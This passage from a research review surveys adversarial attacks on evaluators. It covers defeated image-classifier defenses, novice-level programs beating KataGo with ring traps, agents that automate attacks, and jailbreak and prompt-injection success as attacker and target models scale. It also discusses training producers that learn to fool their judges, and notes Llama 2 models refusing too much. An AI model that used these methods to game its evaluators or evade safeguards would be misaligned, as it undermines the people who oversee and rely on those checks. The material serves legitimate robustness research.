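The next round involved defenses in general, most of which tried to label altered pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues reviewed the papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found nine defenses that were said to resist attackers with full access but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the researchers called *obfuscated gradients*. Altered pictures that fooled the classifier still existed close to the originals, but the gradient no longer pointed toward them. The researchers got around six of these seven defenses completely and one partially.

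The gradients failed for different reasons. Some defenses put a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, in front of the classifier. Others added randomness, which made the gradient from any single run misleading. A few passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. An attacker can recover a usable gradient by replacing a step like rounding with a smooth approximation, averaging over many random runs, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long chain.

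One defense, thermometer encoding, rewrote each brightness value as a string of ones and zeros, so 0.66 became 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, compared with the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The combination did worse because its inventors had trained it on attacks that were too weak.

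In the original paper, pictures altered to fool a different model reduced the classifier's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. More information should never make an attacker less successful, so the full-access attack must have failed to use the extra information.

Another defense randomly resized and padded each picture. Its inventors had dismissed a more thorough attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense by averaging over the random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. They also argue that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power is not meaningful, because a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

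The seven also included a detector that measured how far a picture lay from its neighbors. Its inventors had tried to evade it and failed. But it missed altered pictures that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, even when the attacker didn't know a detector existed.

### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

Inventors had tested hardly any of the defenses in the 2017 study against adaptive attacks. They tested about a third of new defenses this way in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the better tests had produced better defenses. They circumvented thirteen defenses from the field's main conferences without needing new techniques. Twelve of the thirteen groups of inventors acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

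The most common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. Some inventors also stopped their attacks too soon, or gave them an objective that could be fully achieved without fooling the classifier.

A detector by Roth and colleagues shows how a careful test can go wrong. It added random noise to a picture and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted more than they would for an ordinary picture. Some standard attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so a little noise flips it back. Others continue until the classifier is abnormally confident in the wrong label, and noise then reduces that confidence by an unusual amount. The detector caught both kinds, and Roth and colleagues reported that it detected 71% of attacks. They had also tried an attack designed to withstand the noise, but it still produced abnormal confidence.

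Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary picture of something else and altered the original until the classifier gave it the same scores as that picture. The classifier's confidence was then typical, and the detector caught only 17% of these attacks. A version of the detector that needed more computation, with ten kinds of noise and thousands of runs of the classifier for each picture, caught only 10%. Each of its ten checks could raise a false alarm, so each had to be less sensitive. After one more improvement to the attack, the detector caught none of the altered pictures, though it still flagged some ordinary ones.

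This is one of the two detectors whose claims were modest enough to pass Tramèr's later comparison with the best classifiers, but its claims were evidently still wrong.

Another of the thirteen defenses was designed to make gradients useless. At each layer, the network kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so even a small change to a picture altered which values remained. Its inventors reported that, with adversarial training added, the defense kept 50% accuracy after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient by averaging over 20,000 randomly disturbed copies of the picture, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

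A third defense made so many random choices that it sometimes mislabeled unaltered pictures. For some pictures, the chance of this was 5% to 10% per attempt, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same picture until the classifier made a mistake. Taking more random samples per decision would fix this but require more computation.

### What survived, and what it costs

Adversarial training has held up since 2018. In each round, the developer attacks the training pictures using the model's current parameters, then adjusts the model to label the altered pictures correctly. The attacks change as the model changes, and the developer keeps adjusting the model to them until training ends. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each training step takes about nine times as much computation when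 the attack takes ten steps.

Researchers now usually measure robustness with RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 75.3% of pictures correctly when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range, compared with 47% in 2018 under nearly the same limit. It labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary model labels 99.5% correctly.

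The averages are much lower. CIFAR-100 has pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but in a hundred categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand categories.

| Collection and limit on pixel changes | Robust models | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, about 3% | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, about 3% | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 96.1% |
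| ImageNet, about 1.6% | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 91.0% |

Part of the difference in accuracy on ordinary inputs arises because the robust models often have older designs. When Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. So adversarial training makes models more resistant to attack, but they make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Athalye and colleagues also note that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against other kinds.

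No future attack within the stated limit can overturn the figures for certified defenses. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of 78.1% for the best CIFAR-10 model among networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. This figure is not comparable with the 75.3% above, because certificates generally cover much smaller changes. The best-known certification method averages the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the picture, and its guarantee often doesn't cover every change that a person would fail to notice. The method also requires a lot of computation, as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

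### What larger models added

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether adversarial training simply needed more scale. They trained models with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted a formula to the results. If the artificial pictures were perfect, the model's loss (a measure of its errors) would be

*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> + *E*

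where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but *E* stays however large they get.

According to the formula, earlier developers had trained models that were too large on too little data. With the same amount of training computation, a model with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million. With more computation, the researchers raised the record from about 71% to 73.7%, using 300 million artificial pictures, compared with 50,000 pictures in the original training set.

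But the formula also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times what the record model used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

People's accuracy seems to have about the same upper limit. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the record model. If we assume that they would have labeled all the others correctly, their average accuracy is 90.5%. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some now clearly showed a different object, and others showed nothing recognizable. Without the invalid pictures, the model scores 79.5% and people about 96.5%. Three team members are a small sample, but the result suggests that some of the apparent failures are flaws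 in the test, though most of the gap between the model and people remains with or without the invalid pictures.

So scale helps, but very slowly. Ordinary classifiers have nearly solved CIFAR-10, but the best defended classifier still mislabels a quarter of the pictures after changes of 3% per pixel.

### Detectors and automated attackers since 2025

Researchers still propose new detectors, and good practice now includes attacking them. *GraphRectify* (2026), for example, ends its evaluation with attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a range of detectors based on an older idea, measuring how far a picture's inner-layer values lie from those of ordinary pictures. None resisted an attacker who could calculate the detector's gradient, and an attack aimed at one of them also evaded another.

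One detector in that study appeared at first to catch every adaptive attack. But the researchers had set its alarm threshold using the same pictures they had fitted it to. On new pictures, it falsely flagged 77% of those that had not been attacked.

A more promising approach looks at the attacker's behavior over time. An attacker who can't see inside a model usually has to submit many similar pictures and compare the answers, so a *stateful* detector records queries to spot such a series. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack got past its detector only by adding so much noise that the alteration was no longer subtle. However, the detector's own inventors ran the test, and the thirteen defenses of 2020 are a reason to be cautious about such results. The method also can't help against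 an attacker who has a copy of the model and can search in private.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needs individual attention. AI agents have since automated some of them. To build *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defenses with public code. They found 211 suitable papers, but most of the code would no longer run, leaving 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, which used similar ideas in much tidier code. For each defense, an agent receives the paper and the code and has to write a program that alters images to defeat it.

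In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. In the conference version that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, *AutoAdvExBench*, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. Several agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the course exercises. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 did nearly as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but broke only 13% of the real defenses. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from working with messy research code.

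So in 2025 the agents could break some published defenses unaided, but not most. Those models are now well over a year old, and 37% is probably a low estimate for current ones. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining ideas from them. Automated attacks that are easy to run would also help defenders, because inventors could test their defenses against them before publishing. Many of the failures described here happened because inventors had tested too little.

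### How far the record applies to stronger evaluators

Most of these attackers knew the evaluator's parameters and could calculate exactly how each pixel affected its verdict, advantages that a producer in training usually lacks. But they could make only tiny changes to a picture someone else had chosen, while a language model can write anything. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so a figure like 75% accuracy under attack shouldn't be read as an estimate for judges of text.

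These failures are also weaker evidence about the effect of an evaluator's strength than their number might suggest. The detectors of 2017 were mostly small networks or simple statistics, and nobody had made them much more capable than the classifiers they protected or the tools that attackers used. Their failures show that detectors are fragile when someone optimizes against them, but not what would have happened to a detector with far greater general ability.

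Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their record model, and it labeled 44% of them correctly. People labeled about 64% correctly. This is a little evidence that a more capable evaluator can catch many deceptions that worked on a weaker one. But the attack had targeted the record model, and the researchers caution that these figures do not indicate how GPT-4 or people would do if someone attacked them directly.

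Zhang and colleagues did attack highly capable models, though without access to their internals. They used a technique from 2016 to alter pictures so that they fooled publicly available networks that match images with text, then showed the pictures to six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to have a person misidentified or an explicit picture accepted, between 22% and 100% succeeded, depending on the model and the task. The commercial models had far more general ability than the networks used to prepare the pictures, but this did not protect them. In the misidentification tests, however, success fell almost to zero when the researchers halved the limit on changes to each pixel, to about 1.6%.

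In one test, the researchers showed several of the models a portrait of a woman next to an altered copy. The models said the two pictures showed different people. When asked which picture someone had manipulated, every model chose the right one and pointed to visible noise. The models could notice the tampering but didn't until someone asked. However, the attackers had not optimized the picture against that second question.

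## Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Go tests the effect of a large lead in ability more cleanly than the image detectors did. Players have ratings, the rules determine the winner, and the best programs are far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that plays at a novice's level but beat one of these programs in 97% of games.

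In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of it than the other. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the group and removes it from the board.

The superhuman program was KataGo, then the strongest available to the public. It learned Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. A search then explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of positions searched before each move measures the computation used per decision. With no search, the network plays about as well as a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 512 positions per move, KataGo's rating is over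 600 points above the best human's, which would mean winning about 97% of games against that player.

KataGo's training by self-play gave good reason to expect that it would be hard to exploit. Self-play is a form of adversarial training, because the program always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it. An idealized form of self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Any weakness that was easy to find should have come up in training and been corrected.

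### Training against a frozen copy

The adversary started as a random network with 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see which replies the network rated highest, but it had no access to the parameters. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it began to win.

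A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It steered KataGo into positions where KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and KataGo passed, although it was behind on points. The adversary then passed too and won. A person might also have passed, since the game would have looked won under the rules people normally use, but KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on. Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, but the adversary never won once KataGo examined 32 positions per move.

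The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. (The rule created a weakness of its own, because a player sometimes ought to pass, and another adversary learned to exploit that.) They repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary used about 14% of KataGo's training computation and found a much more serious flaw, which worked on the unpatched program too:

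| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Extra computation per move helped KataGo, but not nearly enough. Examining ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, while the adversary examined only 600. Wang and colleagues also revisited ten losing moves that KataGo had made after examining 1,600 positions. When it examined 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of the ten cases. But the adversary's training included opponents that searched more, and by the end it was setting its traps further ahead. In five cases from games the adversary won against KataGo at a million positions per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

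The adversary is otherwise a very weak player. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it earned a rank of around 17 kyu, which is novice level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary, so a single rating can't represent their relative strength. An early version of KataGo, far weaker than the final one, resisted the later stages of the attack better. The researchers suspect this was luck, because the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves and some of them happened to save it.

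### The misjudged ring

In the games it wins, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, usually around a few of the adversary's own stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. A person with a few months' experience might well have seen the danger and saved the group.

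KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the network seems to judge a group's safety by passing information from point to point along it. In a ring, the information comes back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties several times without detecting the repetition, so it rates the group as very safe. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits one of the tests in the study. When the researchers broke a ring by changing the color of a single stone, the network's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the new color made almost no difference to the game.

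KataGo's network evaluates positions. It gives a very high score to a nearly lost position, and the adversary has learned to steer games toward such positions. The result is therefore relevant to judges, even though it comes from a contest between two players.

The flaw also exists in other Go programs. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both running at settings that should make them superhuman. Those rates are low, presumably because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

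A person could adapt the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs.

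### Three attempts at a defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the attack by starting about 0.08% of its practice games from hand-picked positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a version that used search. But after the researchers trained the adversary further, it still won by capturing rings, taking 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

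A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three defenses. The first was more of this training. The second alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary, for nine rounds. The third was a new program trained from scratch with a different type of network. KataGo and most similar programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighboring points, and this design might have caused the weakness. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

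The first two defenses stopped the attacks they had trained on. After nine rounds, the final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries, provided that it searched a little. Newly trained adversaries beat all three:

| Defense | New adversary's training, as a share of the defended program's | Adversary's win rate (positions the program examined per move) |
|---|---|---|
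| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| Same version, attack without a ring | 6% | 91% (512) |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| Same program, different adversary | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

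The shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the researchers started from. This matters most for the vision transformer, which they had trained only briefly. Most of the 467% is the original adversary's training, and the additional training took about three quarters as much compute as the program's own. The researchers estimate on their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that this program was just short of superhuman. Even the original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. Convolutional networks are therefore not the cause of the vulnerability, or at least not the only one.

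Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. KataGo's developer gives a similar account in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has little data on them, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well to them. There are also a huge number of ways to fight over a ring, depending on its size, what is inside it and how many liberties each group has. An adversary needs only one that works, so training the network on that one leaves many others for the next adversary to find.

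The attack without a ring exploited a rule that forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gave away two stones in a situation where this rule prevented it from taking one back. The rule almost never affects the best move, and according to the developer, the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule is changed. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgment of rings.

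The defenses did make attacks require more computing. The original adversary took about 1,200 days of computing on a single V100, a standard graphics chip, to reach a 94% win rate against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolate that passing 90% against the May 2023 version would take around 10,000 days on the same chip. They think enough adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical.

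But defending this way also takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo against them. The defended program also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended original when both examined 4,096 positions per move. A person of ordinary skill could still have saved the game for any of the defended programs by stepping in at the right moment.

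### Results since 2024

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the 97% result without correction, along with an earlier attack by Timbers and colleagues that learns the best response to a given program. That attack beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 positions per move, so the evidence doesn't come only from KataGo or from one research team.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin had a head start of two stones and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The report describes the deciding game as a cautious contest over territory, with no sign of a ring attack, so the match is evidence about ordinary playing strength. Pelrine, by contrast, had given a KataGo bot a head start of nine stones and won. The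 newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and later versions may be more resistant.

### How much applies to a frozen judge

One objection to generalizing from Go is that KataGo couldn't learn during the match. A professional who lost a large ring of stones would probably not lose another the same way the next day, but KataGo lost hundreds of games like this because its network never changed. A judge that stays frozen while it supplies a producer's reward can't learn either. Its owner can retrain it between runs, but KataGo's developers retrained KataGo and new adversaries still beat it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update during play but did not test them.

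The adversary also had about a million practice games against an exact copy of its opponent. A producer in reinforcement learning practices against the actual judge too, but usually with fewer attempts and less information. The Go adversary could look up KataGo's likely reply in any position, whereas a producer normally sees only a score for a finished answer. Someone with a handful of tries against an evaluator they can't copy is much worse off than either. Pelrine did beat unfamiliar bots, but only after studying the games of an adversary that had already practiced.

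KataGo's lack of general reasoning is harder to interpret. It can't count liberties one by one, or infer that such a weak opponent must be attempting a trick. A language model can check step by step and suspect tricks if it has room to write out its reasoning, but Go can't show how much that would help. Some judges don't have that room, including the one in the arithmetic experiment.

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be easier to defend than most domains, because the possible moves are limited, the programs play far better than people and the training is adversarial from the start. But Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Self-play produces a narrow range of games, while a language model has seen far more varied material. Even so, a language model acting as a judge may still have seen few outputs like those a producer learns to make through long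 training against it. FAR.AI, whose researchers worked on both studies, has used the result in a wider argument about alignment.

Another difference is that the Go adversary had no realistic chance of winning by good play, so it could earn reward only by finding a flaw. A producer that can solve many of its problems is also rewarded for correct answers, so training can reinforce solving problems as well as deceiving the evaluator. The comparison with Go is closest on problems that the producer can't solve.

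## Experiments that vary the strength of attacker and target language models

The Go studies matched very weak players against a very strong program. Language models come in many sizes, so researchers can vary the strength of both sides and measure how much being more capable than the attacker protects the target. In most of these experiments, the target is a chatbot and the attack is a *jailbreak*, a message that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The chatbot is also an evaluator, because it has to judge each request before acting on it. Granting a harmful request is a false acceptance.

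### How much a lead in ability protects

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the stronger side. The researchers tested 22 attacker models against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. They first removed the attackers' safety training, because many would otherwise have refused to take part. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts to get its target to comply with each of 50 harmful requests. It used four conversational methods that imitate human testers, such as rewording a request after a refusal or building up to it over several messages. A model that took no part in the attack judged which attempts had worked.

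The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. The best result any attacker achieved against a given target fell gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 62%, and steeply once the target scored higher. A sigmoid (S-shaped) curve fits these best results well, with an R² of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect fit. That figure excludes four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than expected from their scores.

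The researchers then related success to the capability gap itself. They converted each percentage *p* to a logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the fitted relation is

logit(success) = *k* × gap + *b*

The median line across targets has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. Panfilov and colleagues used it to forecast how human attackers will do against future models, assuming a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula gives a success rate of 31% against a target with the same score, where the gap is zero, and 64% against a target that scores 80%. Success falls to 11% if the target scores 95%, making about half as many errors as the person, and to about 2% if it scores 98%.

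The relation held for models outside the original fit, which is a reason to take it seriously. A curve fitted only to the Qwen2.5 family came close to the results for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, all of which scored higher than every attacker.

An exam in academic subjects is only a proxy for skill at spotting manipulation, and the experiment did not hold safety training constant. More capable models are often newer and may have had more or better safety training, so part of the trend attributed to general ability may be due to that training. The early Llama models, which departed from the curve, show how large its effects can be. Three were Llama 2 models, which are known for refusing too much, so part of their robustness probably came with false alarms on harmless requests. The fourth, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama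 models fit the curve.

The forecast also assumes that the four automated methods represent how people attack. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests. They also note that a weak model trained specifically to attack might do much better than its exam score implies.

### Larger classifiers are only sometimes harder to fool

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested more typical evaluators. They turned language models into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognizing spam, deciding whether a film review was positive, and choosing the more harmless of two chatbot replies. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

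The attacks inserted a short string of text that left the correct answer unchanged. One chose the string at random, one used the classifier's parameters to calculate promising changes, and one searched for a string without access to the parameters. The researchers counted only inputs that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack, so a failure could not simply reflect an inability to classify the original input.

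On film reviews, the calculated attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time but the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Model size made no difference on the task of picking the longer of two words. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on the harmlessness task but not on spam.

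This was hard to predict from accuracy on ordinary inputs. The smallest Pythia model correctly classified about 98% of ordinary emails, and the largest about 99%. Ordinary training does not reward correct answers on strings that nobody would write, which may be why larger models do not reliably learn to handle them. Howe and colleagues also suspect that the small Qwen2.5 models inherited some robustness on easy tasks because larger models wrote much of their training data.

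*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models, which act as judges by scoring a chatbot's replies during its training. It compared three reward models from one series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and one type of attack succeeded more often as model size increased.

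### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues also put the classifiers through repeated rounds of adversarial training on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image classifiers.

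In one experiment, with Pythia on spam, they measured the attacker's and defender's computation as a share of what it took to train the original language model. Before adversarial training, an attack that used one millionth of that amount succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used one hundred-thousandth, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For a model with 11.6 billion parameters, the original training takes about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, so the attack would take about 2 × 10^16 and the defense about 2 × 10^17. The defense takes ten times as much computation as one attack, but the defender does it only once, while the attacker has to run a new search for each email.

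The attacker can also respond by searching for longer. To see which side benefits when both use more computation, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training computation doubles the computation the attacker needs. The slopes were below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only about 1.4 times as much computation to offset a doubling of the training computation, and an attacker who also doubled their computation would succeed more than 2% of the time.

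Larger models benefited more from adversarial training, so Howe and colleagues think that defense could eventually require fewer resources than attack if the trend continues. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, was less hopeful in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, an October 2024 talk about the earlier results. He said that defenders still needed orders of magnitude more resources than attackers, and that size hardly changed the balance because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets.

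In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalyzed the Pythia data and found some support for the hopeful view. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger needed only about four times as much adversarial training, while its original training took ten times as much. Adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of the original training computation for small models to 0.03% for large ones. But this is the computation needed to pass one fixed test, and real attackers can increase their efforts. Canale also warns that the result covers a single measure of a single risk. Canale's survey of earlier work found trends in both directions. For instance, attacks that show a model many examples of bad behavior need fewer examples when the model is larger.

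A defender also can't know which attack to train against. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers on attacks that added text in one place, then tested them on attacks that added it elsewhere. The large models kept most of their robustness when the new position was close to the old one, while the small models kept much less. No model kept its robustness reliably when the new position was far away.

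### Raising the price of an attack

Two models with the same attack success rate can take very different amounts of effort to break. A test that allows ten attempts, for example, counts a model as broken whether the attack succeeds on the first attempt or the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted the arithmetic operations that each attack used. It compared three Qwen2.5 chat models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using three types of attack.

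| Type of attack | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success, 0.5 → 7 billion parameters | Increase in cost | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made disguises for the request | 8.2 → 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% → 94% |
| A second model rewrites the request after each failure | 15.5 → 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% → 97% |
| Search that uses the target's parameters | 20.0 → 399.7 | 20 times | 99% → 73% |

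Every attack took more computation against the larger model, but only the most demanding one became noticeably less successful, and an attacker could choose a less demanding one. Part of the increase arises because each query to a larger model takes more computation, even if the attack needs no more attempts, so that part doesn't reflect better judgment.

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its *work factor*. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should try to raise it until attacks are not worthwhile, since perfect robustness is unrealistic. That is sensible when attackers weigh the effort against what they stand to gain. But these attacks needed very little compute to begin with. Even the most compute-intensive type took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card to run on 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request, so a twentyfold increase may not deter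 anyone.

Prevention would mean that the success rate stops rising however much the attacker optimizes. This happened in one experiment, where the researchers optimized attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and then used them on Qwen3-8B, a larger model from a newer series. The attacks worked on only 15% of requests. Their success rate leveled off early, so further optimization using feedback from only the small model would probably have added little.

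For ready-made disguises, the attack that needs the least compute, training made more difference than model size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after successive stages of training. The disguises succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage, in which the model imitated good answers, and 90% of the time after the last, which used reinforcement learning. In another comparison, a model with extra safety training was slightly harder to break with disguises than the version without it, but parameter-based search succeeded 67% of the time on the model with extra training and 36% on the other. The researchers attribute this to the safety training having used attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings that such a search produces.

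### Longer reasoning by the target

A defender can also let the target reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled, while the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. With the attacker's effort held fixed, the attack's success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers had not adversarially trained the models for the task.

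Longer reasoning did not help the target model where the rules were unclear. In a test with harmful requests, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually started by removing signs of bad intent until the request arguably broke no rule. Reasoning for longer can help a model apply a clear rule more reliably, but it doesn't determine what an unclear rule forbids.

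Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the middle three. Doubling the number of attempts needed is a real improvement against human attackers, but it helps little against a program that can make thousands of attempts.

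Later studies found narrower benefits. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with reasoning limits of 100 to 16,000 tokens. One test used *prompt injection*, in which the material a model is working on contains instructions that it should ignore. Raising the limit increased the share of these instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from 35% to about 75%. But the models hardly improved at refusing plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

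Wu and colleagues also looked for harmful content in the reasoning itself, and found it more often when models reasoned for longer. As one model's reasoning got longer, the share of injected instructions that left no trace in it fell from about 90% to under 20%. A longer text has more places where harmful content can appear, which matters if outsiders can read the reasoning or if the model can use tools while it reasons.

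The benefit also depends on how robust the target already was. In the OpenAI study, an image-reading version of o1 misclassified 46% of a set of altered pictures, and the most reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that a model has to make sense of an altered input before it can usefully reason about it. They told three image-reading models to ignore any text in a picture, then let an attacker with full access alter the picture. The instruction clearly helped the model with the most adversarial training, but it made little difference to the one with less and did not protect the one with none. Extra computation likewise helped most when the model was already robust.

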